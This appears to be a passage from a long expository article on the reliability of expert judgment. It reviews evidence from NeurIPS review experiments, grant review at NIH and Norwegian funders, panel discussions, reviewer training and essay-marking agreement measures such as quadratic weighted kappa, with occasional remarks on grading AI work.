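A bell curve is symmetrical, however, so the same calculation predicts that committees would find it just as hard to agree on the worst 3% of papers. Rejections look consistent partly because they cover three-quarters of submissions. Bast's experiment gives some evidence that weak papers are easier to recognize. One ESA committee had 20 clear rejects (papers with at least one score of −2 and no positive scores) and the other had 17. Neither committee considered accepting any of the other's clear rejects. Nine papers were clear accepts in one committee, with the top score from every reviewer, but the other committee rejected four of them.

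These numbers are small, but the difference has a plausible explanation. One serious error can be enough to reject a paper, and reviewers who find it will probably agree that it matters. But to agree that a paper is among the best, they have to value the same strengths. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* reached a similar conclusion from citation counts, though on weaker evidence.

More reviews per paper would improve acceptance decisions more than the selection of the best papers. In a simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, going from three reviews to eight raised the acceptance rate of papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10% from 74% to 90%. The chance that a paper in the top 0.5% became a spotlight or oral rose only from 37% to 43%, because extra reviews did not reduce the noise that chairs added. The same problem would arise if a panel scored a hundred AI-written research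 proposals and its chair then picked the best three.

### Ethics flags

NeurIPS reviewers could also flag a paper for a separate ethics review. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* reports that one set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were flagged by both. Percent agreement was nearly 96%, but kappa was about 0.11.

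The review form linked to ethics guidelines and listed seven kinds of concern, such as privacy and discrimination. But reviewers had to answer yes or no to whether the paper needed an ethics review, and the form did not specify how serious a concern had to be. The chairs reported that reviewers were unsure which papers to flag. The counts can't show whether one committee missed a problem the other saw, or whether both saw it and only one thought it needed a review. Clearer criteria would help mainly in the second case, while missed problems call for more readers or a more deliberate search.

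The committees flagged nearly the same number of papers, 23 and 22, but each missed 86% or 87% of the papers that the other flagged. The similar totals therefore don't show that the committees applied the same standard. Likewise, if experts flag dangerous advice in AI medical answers, a stable overall rate would not show that they are flagging the same answers.

### What the chairs said about the disagreements

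After the conference announced its decisions, area chairs and senior area chairs of the 203 disputed papers could read the other committee's reviews and discussion. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked for their opinions and received responses about 99 papers. In 48% of responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee had been right.

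The decisions themselves suggest that borderline cases played a smaller role. If committees count as agreeing whenever the area chairs' notes would have allowed a matching decision, the disagreement rate falls from 23.0% to 16.0%, which removes about three in ten disagreements. However, this looser definition would also raise the agreement expected by chance.

In their comments, the chairs mostly gave three reasons why the committees reached different decisions. Some papers were borderline, and one committee was a little more generous. In other cases, reviewers disagreed about how valuable a contribution was or how serious its limitations were. Sometimes one committee found a significant problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work. The conference eventually rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, one of them as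 a spotlight, because of a fatal flaw.

Averaging scores is a reasonable way to handle borderline papers and differences in taste, but it can hide an error that only one reviewer found. High scores from the other reviewers don't make a wrong proof correct, so those reviewers need to check the objection before anyone averages the scores.

The survey also suggests that the chairs found it hard to judge their own decisions impartially. Among responses that took a side, 45 backed the chair's own committee for every 7 that backed the other. If both chairs of a disputed paper had weighed the same reviews impartially, they should usually have agreed, and about half of them would have sided against their own committee. Chairs who had done careful work may have been more likely to respond, which could explain some of the imbalance. Both committees responded for only 18 papers, too few to test this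 explanation.

### Co-authors disagree too

Co-authors often disagree about the relative merits of their own papers, even though they have spent far longer on them than the few hours a reviewer does. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, asked NeurIPS 2021 authors with several submissions to rank them by scientific contribution. When two co-authors had both ranked the same pair of joint papers without a tie, they disagreed about which was better 32% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, its decisions conflicted with the author's ranking 34% of the time.

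Rastogi and colleagues argue that this casts doubt on the idea that every paper has a single true quality, since authors would be the most likely to know it. The result also has less radical explanations. Two papers from the same team may be too close in quality to rank easily, and a co-author may favor the paper they worked on more. Authors returned only 35.5% of the requested rankings. Still, the study makes it harder to blame inconsistent decisions entirely on rushed or unqualified reviewers.

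Authors were also poor at predicting the conference's decisions. Their median estimate of a paper's chance of acceptance was 70%, although they were told in the survey that the acceptance rate in recent years was about 21%. Above 35%, papers with higher estimates were not accepted more often.

### Limits of the experiment

Some authors put more effort into defending the copy that seemed more likely to be accepted. In 50 cases they commented only on the copy with the higher average score. The conference accepted two of those papers, so complete neglect of one copy can explain very few of the 203 disagreements, though partial neglect is harder to detect.

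Committees accepted 22.7% of duplicated papers, compared with 25.8% of papers outside the experiment, a larger gap than chance would normally produce. The program chairs suspect that authors' behavior contributed. If authors' neglect caused the whole gap by turning acceptances by both committees into acceptances by one, accept precision would have been about 67% without it. That is an extreme assumption, and the initial scores are evidence against it. Reviewers gave those scores before authors responded, and their correlation of 0.575 already implies an accept precision of little more than 50%.

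### Since 2021

No conference appears to have repeated the experiment since, although NeurIPS received 30,709 submissions in 2026, according to Arbuzov and colleagues. Huang counts the 2014 and 2021 experiments as the only direct measurements, leaving out the small ESA study. The International Conference on Machine Learning ran a large randomized experiment in 2026, but it compared rules on reviewers' use of AI. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that allowing reviewers to use language models made almost no difference to scores or decisions. However, 22.5% of surveyed reviewers who were not allowed to use them said they used them anyway.

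Huang tried to estimate consistency without duplicating any papers. He fitted a statistical model to 134,912 public reviews from the International Conference on Learning Representations, another leading AI conference. He then used the model to simulate pairs of committees for each year from 2017 to 2025. The simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no clear trend as the conference grew.

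The model did less well when Huang checked it against the NeurIPS 2021 results. With four reviewers per paper, the usual number that year by his count, it predicted disagreement on 21.9% of papers that were not withdrawn, against the 26.6% observed. The public scores date from after discussion, so the model may overstate reliability for the same reason as the 2014 model. It also assumes that chairs always follow the scores in the same way. When Huang added randomness to the chairs' decisions, predicted disagreement rose to 25.7%, which would account for most of the gap.

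## Grant review and the limits of expertise, discussion and training

Grant reviewers judge research that nobody has done yet, so they depend on opinion even more than conference reviewers do. Funders try to make reviewers' judgments more consistent by recruiting specialists, convening panels and training them to use the scoring scale the same way. Studies have tested each of these measures, and most found small gains or none.

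### No agreement on 25 applications

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sends each grant application to about three scientists, who write critiques and score it from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor) before a panel meets to discuss it. In a study published in 2018, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison recreated this process with 43 reviewers and 25 cancer research applications. They collected 83 overall scores, two to four for each application. The estimated reliability of a single review was zero, with a 95% interval whose upper limit was 0.14. Even at that limit, the mean of three reviews would have a reliability of 0.33.

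Two scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for two different applications, according to The Incidental Economist's *Why the Medical Research Grant System Could Be Costing Us Great Ideas*. The reviewers also did not distinguish applications that NIH had funded immediately from those that had needed resubmission.

Reviewers agreed no more in their written critiques than in their scores. They differed on an application's strengths and weaknesses, and on what score a given number of weaknesses deserved. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) quotes one of the investigators, who said that each reviewer was consistent in converting weaknesses into a score. But three weaknesses might mean a 2 to one reviewer and a 5 to another. Teaching everyone the same conversion would remove that difference, but reviewers would still notice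 different weaknesses.

### Were the applications too similar?

NIH had funded all 25 applications, so they probably ranked in roughly the top 18% of submissions. The low agreement might therefore reflect the applications' narrow range of quality more than poor judgment. In 2021, statisticians tested this possibility with two sets of scores that covered the full range of quality. One set was for 2,076 NIH applications, and the other was for 72 applications to a biomedical program whose reviews the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS) had organized. The reliability of a single review was 0.34 in the NIH set and 0.37 in the AIBS set. For the mean of three reviews, it was 0.61 and 0.64.

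The statisticians then recalculated reliability for only the best applications. In both sets, it fell to about zero when they kept fewer than roughly 70% of the pool. When they kept only the worst applications, reliability stayed near zero until the group included more than 40% to 45% of the pool. This suggests that reviewers could distinguish among weak applications somewhat better than among strong ones.

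They also warned that an estimate of exactly zero can be a statistical artifact. Analysts estimate the variance in quality by comparing how much scores vary between applications and within them:

quality variance = (between-application mean square − within-application mean square) / reviews per application.

If chance makes this negative, the software reports zero. In the statisticians' example, 55 applications had three reviews each and a true single-review reliability of about 0.04. A sample only one standard deviation below expectation was enough to produce a zero. This is a reason to focus on the Wisconsin experiment's interval, 0 to 0.14, rather than its estimate.

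However, the 2021 analysis probably exaggerates the effect of range restriction, because it ranked applications by the same scores it used to measure agreement. Some applications reached the top group through lucky scores that new reviewers would not repeat, so the group looked more uniform than it was. The Wisconsin reviewers, by contrast, gave their applications new scores.

As a rough calculation, suppose NIH had selected the top 18% of applications using mean scores with a reliability of 0.61, and new reviewers then scored those applications. If quality and errors follow bell curves, single-review reliability would fall from 0.34 to about 0.21, which is still above the Wisconsin interval. NIH's selection would need a reliability of about 0.86 for range restriction alone to lower single-review reliability to 0.14. Range restriction therefore explains part of the Wisconsin result, but probably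 not all.

### Forty-eight proposals and 412 scientists

A more direct test is to give reviewers applications that differ more in quality. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, used data from an experiment in which 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals, giving about 26 reviews per proposal. NIH had funded half of the proposals at the first attempt, and their original panel scores averaged 1.9. The other half were early versions that it had turned down and funded only after revision, and their original scores averaged 3.9.

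Agreement was still low. The average of three reviewers' overall scores had a reliability of about 0.2, and reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers. By the Spearman–Brown formula, both figures imply a reliability of about 0.08 for a single review. A funder would then need 36 reviewers to reach 0.75, more than the experiment had for any proposal.

This result weakens the range-restriction objection but does not settle it. All 48 proposals eventually won funding in some form, so the pool still lacked most of the weak applications NIH receives. The experiment also differed from real review. Its organizers had replaced the applicants' names with invented ones, so reviewers could not rely on reputation, and no money depended on the scores. These differences may have reduced agreement, which would help explain why reliability was so far below the 0.34 in the full NIH sample.

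Reviewers agreed most about the quality of the investigator, for which three reviews had a reliability of 0.29 to 0.35, depending on whether the aim was an exact score or a ranking. They agreed least about the significance of the research, which would need 17 to 21 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5. Forscher and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have judged investigators by counting their publications and past grants, which would lead different reviewers to similar scores whether or not the counts predicted good research.

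The researchers also counted how often the critiques used words of nine types, such as praise and negations. Reviewers had stable habits of wording, but their word counts for the same proposal had almost nothing in common. Reaching a reliability of 0.5 would take at least 86 reviewers for any type of word. Word counts ignore context, so two critiques could raise the same objection in different words and still appear unrelated.

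### The Norwegian registered report

Hesselberg and colleagues published the largest study of real funding decisions in September 2026. It was a registered report, so peer reviewers approved the questions and methods before the researchers analyzed the data. The full dataset contained 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications from 2013 to 2024, all on a scale from 1 (poor) to 7 (excellent). The main analysis used 89,284 of the reviews. Most of the others were excluded because the application had fewer than two reviews by the same type of reviewer, so disagreement couldn't be measured.

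| Funder | Applications | Reviews per application | Reliability of one review | Reliability of the mean | Reviewers needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian Cancer Society | 1,050 | 4.68 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 8 |
| Kavli Trust | 297 | 4.48 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 9 |
| Research Council of Norway | 21,627 | 3.48 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 11 |
| Foundation Dam | 1,716 | 4.58 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 14 |

These figures are a better baseline for expert grading than either NIH experiment because they come from large numbers of real applications, successful and unsuccessful. The Research Council of Norway would need roughly three times as many reviews per application to reach 0.75.

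Hesselberg and colleagues made 15 predictions about what would affect disagreement. The data supported four predictions and contradicted four, and the other seven results were not statistically significant. Most effects were small. Disagreement was about 2% lower in single-gender groups of reviewers than in evenly mixed groups, and the size of the grant made no clear difference. Disagreement fell by about 12% over ten years, which might reflect better matching of reviewers to applications.

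In the Norwegian data, disagreement was about 13% higher in the humanities than in mathematics and the natural sciences. An earlier study at the Austrian Science Fund found the highest reliability in the humanities. Both results can be true, because reliability also depends on how much the applications differ. Almost all the Norwegian data on differences between fields came from the research council, so the council's own panels may also explain the 13% difference.

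### What the variance shares mean

Hesselberg and colleagues also estimated that reviewers accounted for 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, applications for 24.1% and funders for 17.0%. Another 55.2% was residual variation that none of these explained. The funder share fell to 0.5% when the researchers excluded the Kavli Trust, which had only 12 reviewers.

These percentages are shares of the variance in how far a score is from the application's mean, regardless of direction, not of the variance in the scores themselves. Suppose one reviewer always scores two points above the mean and another always scores two points below it. Their scores for the same application differ by four points, but the model would find no difference between the reviewers because both are always two points from the mean. The 3.1% means only that few reviewers are habitually farther from their colleagues than others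 are.

The application share of 24.1% means that some applications divide reviewers more than others do. It does not measure quality. If every reviewer gives one application a 7 and another a 1, disagreement is zero for both, even though their scores are as far apart as possible. Neither share is comparable with an ICC or with the 9% of score variance that came from reviewers' offsets at NeurIPS in 2014.

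Hesselberg and colleagues argue that calibration exercises would not reduce disagreement much because the reviewer share is small. The share cannot support that conclusion by itself, since it would be zero if harsh and lenient reviewers were equally extreme. Their finding that adjusting scores for leniency reduces the average distance by about 1.5% is stronger evidence. If deviations follow a bell curve, this corresponds to about 3% of the variance among scores for the same application. The comparable figure for NeurIPS reviewers was about 16%, so the Norwegian funders had less to gain from correcting for severity.

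### Whether specialists agree more

Hesselberg and colleagues found about 15% more disagreement in specialist reviews, although they had expected specialists to agree more than other reviewers. In-depth reviews, in which a reviewer had greater responsibility for assessing the application, showed about 6% less disagreement. They also counted outside specialists as in-depth reviewers, so the two effects combine to put a specialist about 10% farther from the mean than an ordinary panel member.

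Specialists may disagree more because they notice methodological problems that others miss and differ over how serious those problems are. Funders may also send them the most complex applications. In either case, their greater disagreement would not mean that they are worse judges.

The difference could also come partly from how the study measured disagreement. When two people review an application, each score's distance from their mean is half the gap between the two scores. With three equally noisy reviewers, the average distance from the mean is about 15% larger. The model did not include the number of reviewers. If specialists usually worked in larger groups than other reviewers, some of their extra disagreement would come from group size, and if they worked in smaller groups, the true difference would be larger than the one reported. Either way, the effects are less than a tenth of a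 point on the seven-point scale, which is weak support for choosing reviewers for their expertise or effort.

Specialists also tend to score more harshly. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, studied 725 biomedical applications, each of which two reviewers had scored from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 without discussing it. Reviewers also rated their own expertise on each topic. Those with the most expertise gave scores about 0.84 points worse than those with the least. Gallo and colleagues think specialists find more weaknesses. An application can therefore be at a disadvantage because its reviewers know the subject well. A panel that compares AI-written research plans from several fields could avoid this by choosing graders who know each plan's subject equally well.

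### Agreement about the best applications

The same study is evidence that reviewers agree much more about poor applications than about good ones. Gallo and colleagues called an application fundable if its average score was better than 2.0, as about 15% were. They counted two reviewers as agreeing if their individual scores fell on the same side of that line. Reviewers agreed on 81% to 82% of the unfundable applications but on only 33% to 35% of the fundable ones. Pairs with more expertise agreed no more often than pairs with less.

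Most of this contrast comes from the base rate. The percentages imply that about 37 applications were rated fundable by both reviewers, about 186 by only one, and about 502 by neither. Each reviewer therefore rated about 18% of applications as fundable.

| One reviewer's verdict | Share in which the other reviewer agreed | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Fundable | 28% | 18% |
| Unfundable | 84% | 82% |

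Reviewers agreed so often about unfundable applications mainly because most applications fell into that category. Kappa for the two verdicts together was only about 0.13. Gallo and colleagues estimated the reliability of a single review at 0.23. If scores follow a bell curve, that reliability would produce the same 28% agreement on fundable applications even if reviewers were equally noisy at every level of quality. The low agreement among NeurIPS committees near the top of their range had partly the same cause.

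The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers recognize weak applications more easily than strong ones. The 2021 analysis of NIH and AIBS scores suggests they do, but at one large European program, discussed below, reviewers disagreed more about low-scoring applications.

### Panels agree with themselves

Funders often hold panel meetings to resolve disagreements between an application's assigned reviewers. To study what these meetings achieve, the Wisconsin researchers had four panels of experienced reviewers discuss and score the same pool of NIH applications. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports the results as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement.

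| Comparison | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Individual reviewers before discussion | 0.08 |
| Reviewers on the same panel after discussion | 0.67 |
| Separate panels after discussion | −0.05 |

Discussion brought reviewers' scores within each panel much closer together, but the panels settled on different scores for the same application. Someone who watched a single panel could have mistaken its consensus for evidence about the application's quality. There were only four panels, and the applications were strong, so they differed little in quality. But this narrow range of quality cannot explain the high agreement within each panel, since every panel scored the same applications.

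One reason for the convergence is that reviewers influence each other. At NIH meetings, the scientists assigned to an application announce their scores before the rest of the panel votes. *Laughter and the Chair* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2019) describes how these announcements anchor the other members' scores. Twenty scores from a panel can therefore reflect far fewer than twenty independent judgments.

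Earlier studies by Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) and Obrecht and colleagues (2007) reached similar conclusions. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) summarizes them as finding that discussion reduced disagreement among individual reviewers but did not make the final scores more reliable. The review *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* reports that Fogelholm and colleagues put reliability at about 0.23 for medical grants, within the range that Hesselberg and colleagues later found. Discussion between doctors who review hospital charts seems to have a similar effect.

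Discussion barely changed the correlation between NeurIPS committees' scores in 2021, but the two committees at the 2018 European Symposium on Algorithms agreed noticeably more after discussion. Theoretical computer scientists can sometimes settle an argument by checking a proof, but a grant panel usually cannot check whether an experiment will work. The panel's most confident or senior member may therefore have more influence on the result.

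Discussion does not change most funding decisions either. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites studies in which it moved only 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line. The effect can be larger when new people join. *Peer review of health research funding proposals* describes a national funder that added patients and other stakeholders in a second phase of review. Only 13 of the top 25 proposals from the first phase were still in the top 25 after the second. Agreement also seemed to improve, but without a second panel, the study could not show whether another group would have chosen the same proposals.

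### Why the Marie Curie results look better

Results from the Marie Curie Actions, a European Union program that funds researchers' training and mobility, seem to contradict these findings. Pina and colleagues analyzed 24,897 proposals from 2007 to 2013. Three experts scored each proposal remotely on several criteria, which the program combined into a total from 0 to 100. The same experts then met in Brussels and agreed on a final score. For the median proposal, the three remote scores differed from their mean by an average of 5.4 points. The intraclass correlation was 0.67, and the correlation between the average remote score and the final score was 0.96.

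That last figure is so high largely because the same people gave both scores. The meetings rarely changed the average much, but we can't tell from this whether three other experts would have reached the same result. The NIH study could test that because separate panels scored the same applications.

The 5.4 points are also less impressive than they look, because the final scores had a standard deviation of only 11.0. A five-point difference could easily change a proposal's rank when many proposals score between 70 and 90.

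Pina and colleagues do not say whether their ICC of 0.67 describes one expert's score or the mean of three, but their data strongly suggest the mean. Two experts' scores on the same criterion correlated at only 0.29 to 0.37. Combining the reported correlations with equal weights gives a correlation of about 0.39 between two experts' total scores. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the mean of three experts' total scores would then have a reliability of about 0.66, close to the reported 0.67.

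A single Marie Curie review therefore has a reliability of about 0.4, which is better than the 0.18 to 0.29 at the Norwegian funders but not good. Careful matching of reviewers or a wider range of quality among proposals may explain some of this advantage. Most of the apparent contrast between the two studies disappears when both are compared on single reviews. The Norwegian Cancer Society's mean scores, with 4.7 reviews per application, had a reliability of 0.65.

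One expert's scores on different criteria correlated at about 0.6 to 0.7, roughly twice as strongly as two experts' scores on the same criterion. Experts seemed to form an overall opinion and give similar scores on every criterion, so a rubric with five criteria can be less informative than it looks.

Experts disagreed more about proposals with low scores, perhaps because scores near the top of the scale have little room to differ. Pina and colleagues suggest relying mainly on remote scores and holding meetings for the roughly 15% of proposals on which experts differ widely. This would save most of the cost of the meetings while still letting experts check whether one of them found a problem that the others missed.

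### Training and feedback

*Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* (Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues, 2021) is the only randomized trial of feedback to grant reviewers described here. The trial divided 42 reviewers at the Foundation Dam, one of the four Norwegian funders, into two groups. One group received a single report showing how the whole committee had scored in the previous round. Each member of the other group received two reports comparing their own scores with the committee's. The second report arrived ten days before the deadline, when reviewers could still change their scores.

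| Average gap between two reviewers' scores (10-point scale) | 2017, before feedback | 2018, after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| General feedback | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Individual feedback | 2.2 | 1.9 |

The gap narrowed in both groups, with no statistically significant difference between them. The 95% interval for the extra benefit of individual feedback ran from −0.05 to 0.42 points. A reduction of 0.42 would be about a fifth of the original gap, so a useful effect remains possible. Agreement on whether proposals were eligible improved only in the general feedback group, and the researchers suspect this was an artifact.

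Across all proposals, the reliability of the mean of three reviews rose from 0.33 to 0.43. The trial cannot show whether feedback caused the improvement, because every reviewer received some kind of report. The reviewers also had another year of experience and were scoring different proposals.

Even perfect feedback of this kind would show reviewers only that they are harsher or more generous than their colleagues, or use less of the scale, not which features of a proposal to value.

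In another experiment, training appeared to work very well, but the participants did not review any proposals. They received descriptions that matched particular points on the scale and had to assign the corresponding scores. According to Hesselberg and colleagues' report on the feedback trial, Sattler and colleagues found that people who took a short online course with an 11-minute video reached an ICC of 0.89, compared with 0.61 for people who received only written information.

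That task tests whether people can learn a common scale, which was one of the problems in the Wisconsin experiment, but not whether they notice the same weaknesses or agree on how much those weaknesses matter. Hesselberg and colleagues' 2026 study cites a recent Cochrane review that found only ten controlled trials of reviewer training for grants and journals, and no clear evidence of an effective method. A team that trains experts to grade AI work should therefore test their agreement on new, complete pieces of work as well as on examples that illustrate each score.

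### Partial lotteries near the funding line

If neither expertise nor discussion can reliably separate applications of similar quality, a funder could choose among them at random. In a partial lottery, reviewers eliminate weak applications and the funder then draws lots among the rest. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications* reports that the Wisconsin researchers recommended this approach, and Forscher and colleagues discuss a similar system. The problem is worst when money is scarce. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* notes that success rates were often as low as about 10%, which forces reviewers to choose among many strong applications.

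The case for a lottery depends on how reliable the scores are and how close together they are. If quality and scoring errors both follow bell curves, one can calculate the chance that the higher-scoring of two applications is the better one.

| Gap between mean scores, in standard deviations | Reliability 0.20 | Reliability 0.50 | Reliability 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 54% | 57% | 62% |
| 1 | 64% | 76% | 89% |
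| 2 | 76% | 92% | 99% |

At a reliability of 0.50, which is typical of the Norwegian research council, when two applications score 0.25 standard deviations apart, choosing the higher-scoring one is only slightly better than flipping a coin. A funder would lose little by drawing lots between them. When the gap is two standard deviations, the higher-scoring application is the better one 92% of the time, and a lottery would waste that information. This is why the proposals are for partial lotteries, and why a funder needs to measure reliability before deciding which applications to include in the lottery.

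A lottery would not make funding decisions more reliable, because two independent draws would agree less often than two review panels whose scores contained even a little information about quality. But reviewers would spend less time on distinctions they cannot make, and their shared prejudices could not decide close cases. Forscher and colleagues also cite simulations in which a lottery speeds up discovery by funding projects that reviewers would have overlooked. The results depend on assumptions about how often reviewers miss good projects, and neither research team tested a lottery with real grants.

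A funder needs some way to break ties because it can't support every good application. People who compare AI systems usually don't have to choose a single winner, so they can report a tie when the scores are too close to separate.

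## Essay scoring and how examination boards raised agreement

Examination boards have spent more than a century trying to make individual readers agree more closely, because they can't award grades by lottery and have too many scripts to give each one ten readers. They now report higher agreement than journals or research funders do, partly because of these efforts and partly because they can set questions that are easier to mark.

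### Marking without a common standard

In *Reliability of the Grading of High-School Work in English* (1912), the American researchers Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott had more than 140 English teachers mark the same two examination papers out of 100. Marks ran from 64 to 98 for one paper and from 50 to the high 90s for the other. The pass mark was 75, so either student could have passed or failed depending on the teacher. Starch and Elliott then repeated the study with a geometry paper. Marks ranged even more widely, from 28 to over 90, though one might expect more agreement in geometry. Part of the spread arose because some teachers deducted marks for poor presentation while others considered only the mathematics.

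These ranges are wide partly because so many teachers took part, and each extra marker adds another chance of an extreme mark. Correlations between readers don't have this problem. *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961) reported correlations between 53 readers who graded 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-point scale. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. They received no common criteria because the aim was to find out how educated people disagree when nobody controls the grading.

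Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven of the nine possible grades. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31, close to the reliability of about 0.29 for a single NeurIPS review in 2014. It would take seven such readers to reach a reliability of 0.75. Range restriction can't explain the low correlation, since the students varied widely in ability.

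Diederich and colleagues then used factor analysis, a method that here groups readers whose grades tend to rise and fall together. They found five "schools of thought":

- ideas, including how clear, relevant and well developed they were
- form, meaning organization
- flavor, meaning style and personality
- mechanics, such as grammar and spelling
- wording

An essay with an original argument and poor spelling would get high marks from the first group and low marks from the fourth, which is an example of pattern noise.

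The schools did not simply follow the professions, since readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another. More than half of the variability in grades came from random error or individual preferences rather than the schools, so getting the five schools to agree would not necessarily change it. The number of schools is also uncertain. *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (Torgerson and Green, 1950) found one large shared factor among 20 readers of 38 essays, and three weak groupings that could have been due to chance.

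### The standard procedure

Boards were coordinating their readers long before 1961. A 1922 letter to the editor of *Dartmouth Alumni Magazine* describes an examining board that gave all its readers the same instructions and had them work together for several days under "vigilant chiefs." The board also read every paper near the pass mark twice. Most large examinations now use a more elaborate version of this procedure.

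Essay scoring starts with a rubric, which British boards call a mark scheme. Joanna Williamson's *Principles of AI use in marking* describes several types, in a working paper that Ofqual, England's examination regulator, published in January 2026. An objective scheme specifies one correct answer. Under a points-based scheme, the marker gives credit for each listed element in the answer. Essays usually need a levels-based scheme, in which the marker chooses the level whose description best fits the essay and then picks an exact mark within it. An analytic levels-based scheme describes each aspect of the work separately, while a holistic one combines them in a single description.

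Descriptions such as "well developed" can still mean different things to different markers, so senior examiners also choose sample essays for each score. In *A Scale For Measuring the Merit Of English Writing* (1911), the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed a similar series of real compositions, each better than the last by a known amount, so that an examiner could compare a new essay with them.

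Markers then practice on essays that senior examiners have already scored, and discuss any differences. Before markers can score real scripts, American testing companies commonly require them to pass a qualifying test by matching the agreed scores often enough.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee that a marker will stay consistent for weeks. Boards therefore insert pre-scored answers, known as seeds, among the live ones. *Marking consistency metrics*, a 2018 report for Ofqual by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, explains how this works in England. Senior examiners choose the seeds and give each a "definitive" mark. Seeds make up about 5% of the answers an examiner marks, and the examiner doesn't know which they are. Examiners whose marks fall outside a set tolerance may receive guidance or retraining, or have to stop marking.

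Boards use seeds to check the marker and a second reading to check the mark on a particular script. In blind double marking, two examiners score the same answer without seeing each other's marks. Some English boards award the higher mark if the two are close enough. Others make the second reader a senior examiner and use that person's mark. Tests that routinely use two readers usually send large disagreements to a third reader to adjudicate. Double marking catches a careless score only if the other reader disagrees, and it can't catch errors that both readers make. Agreement should be calculated from the scores given before adjudication, because adjudication removes large disagreements by design.

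Marking every script twice is expensive, and most scripts in England are marked only once. Ofqual (2026) describes the main safeguards as common training, monitoring throughout marking, and sample checks by senior examiners.

No study described here tested these steps separately, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. Rubrics seem to matter a great deal, though. Teachers who marked the geometry paper without a common rubric disagreed by more than 60 marks, but mathematics now has some of the most consistent marking in England.

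### Exact agreement, adjacent agreement and quadratic weighted kappa

Testing programs often report exact agreement, the share of essays to which two markers give the same score, and adjacent agreement, the share on which their scores differ by no more than one point. Adjacent agreement can look impressive on a short scale even if the markers agree little beyond chance. Suppose two markers score 100 essays from 1 to 4:

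| | B gives 1 | B gives 2 | B gives 3 | B gives 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gives 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| A gives 2 | 5 | 23 | 11 | 1 | 40 |
| A gives 3 | 1 | 11 | 23 | 5 | 40 |
| A gives 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 100 |

The two raters give the same score to 54 of the 100 essays and differ by one point on 42, so their adjacent agreement is 96%. If both had assigned scores at random in the same proportions, they would have matched exactly on 34% of essays and come within one point on 82%. Ordinary kappa is only (0.54 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or 0.30.

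Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a common weighted version of kappa, penalizes each difference by its square, so a three-point difference counts nine times as much as a one-point difference:

QWK = 1 − (mean squared difference observed / mean squared difference expected by chance).

In the example, 42 essays have a squared difference of 1 and four have a squared difference of 4, so the observed mean squared difference is (42 + 16) / 100 = 0.58. The mean expected by chance is 1.30, so QWK is 1 − 0.58 / 1.30, or 0.55. Agreement for the same pair of markers could therefore be reported as 96%, 54%, 0.55 or 0.30.

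The length of the scale greatly affects how often markers agree within one point by chance. If they used every score equally often and at random, they would do so 62.5% of the time on a four-point scale but only 14.5% of the time on a 20-point scale. QWK, like the intraclass correlation, is subject to range restriction.

Rhead and colleagues reviewed international research and found exact agreement of 46% to 75% on questions worth six marks, with adjacent agreement of 87% to 98%. Marking in England was broadly within these ranges and stayed stable from 2013 to 2017, although exact agreement in geography was near the bottom of the range. The Texas Education Agency used both exact agreement and quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) in its 2024 study of scoring that combines people and machines.

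Agreement can be much higher on narrow tasks. In one English test for American schoolchildren, students described a picture and raters scored the answers 0, 1 or 2. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) reports a correlation of 0.82 between two human raters. That is far above the 0.31 of 1961, but a picture description leaves raters much less room to disagree than a college essay does.

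### How often students in England get the definitive grade

Students receive grades, so Rhead and colleagues also estimated how often an ordinary examiner's marks would give the same grade as the definitive marks. They used 16.4 million marking events from 2017, of which about 99% were seeds and the rest were double-marked answers.

No examiner marks a student's entire qualification, so they had to combine results from separate questions. For each question, they measured how far examiners' marks varied around the definitive mark. They then added up the variances and took the square root to find the spread for the whole qualification:

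σ_total = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²).

Errors on different questions partly cancel out. If three equally weighted papers each have a standard deviation of 2% of their maximum mark, the combined mark has a standard deviation of 2 / √3, or about 1.2%. The final step was to use a bell curve to calculate how often an error of that size would move a student across a grade boundary.

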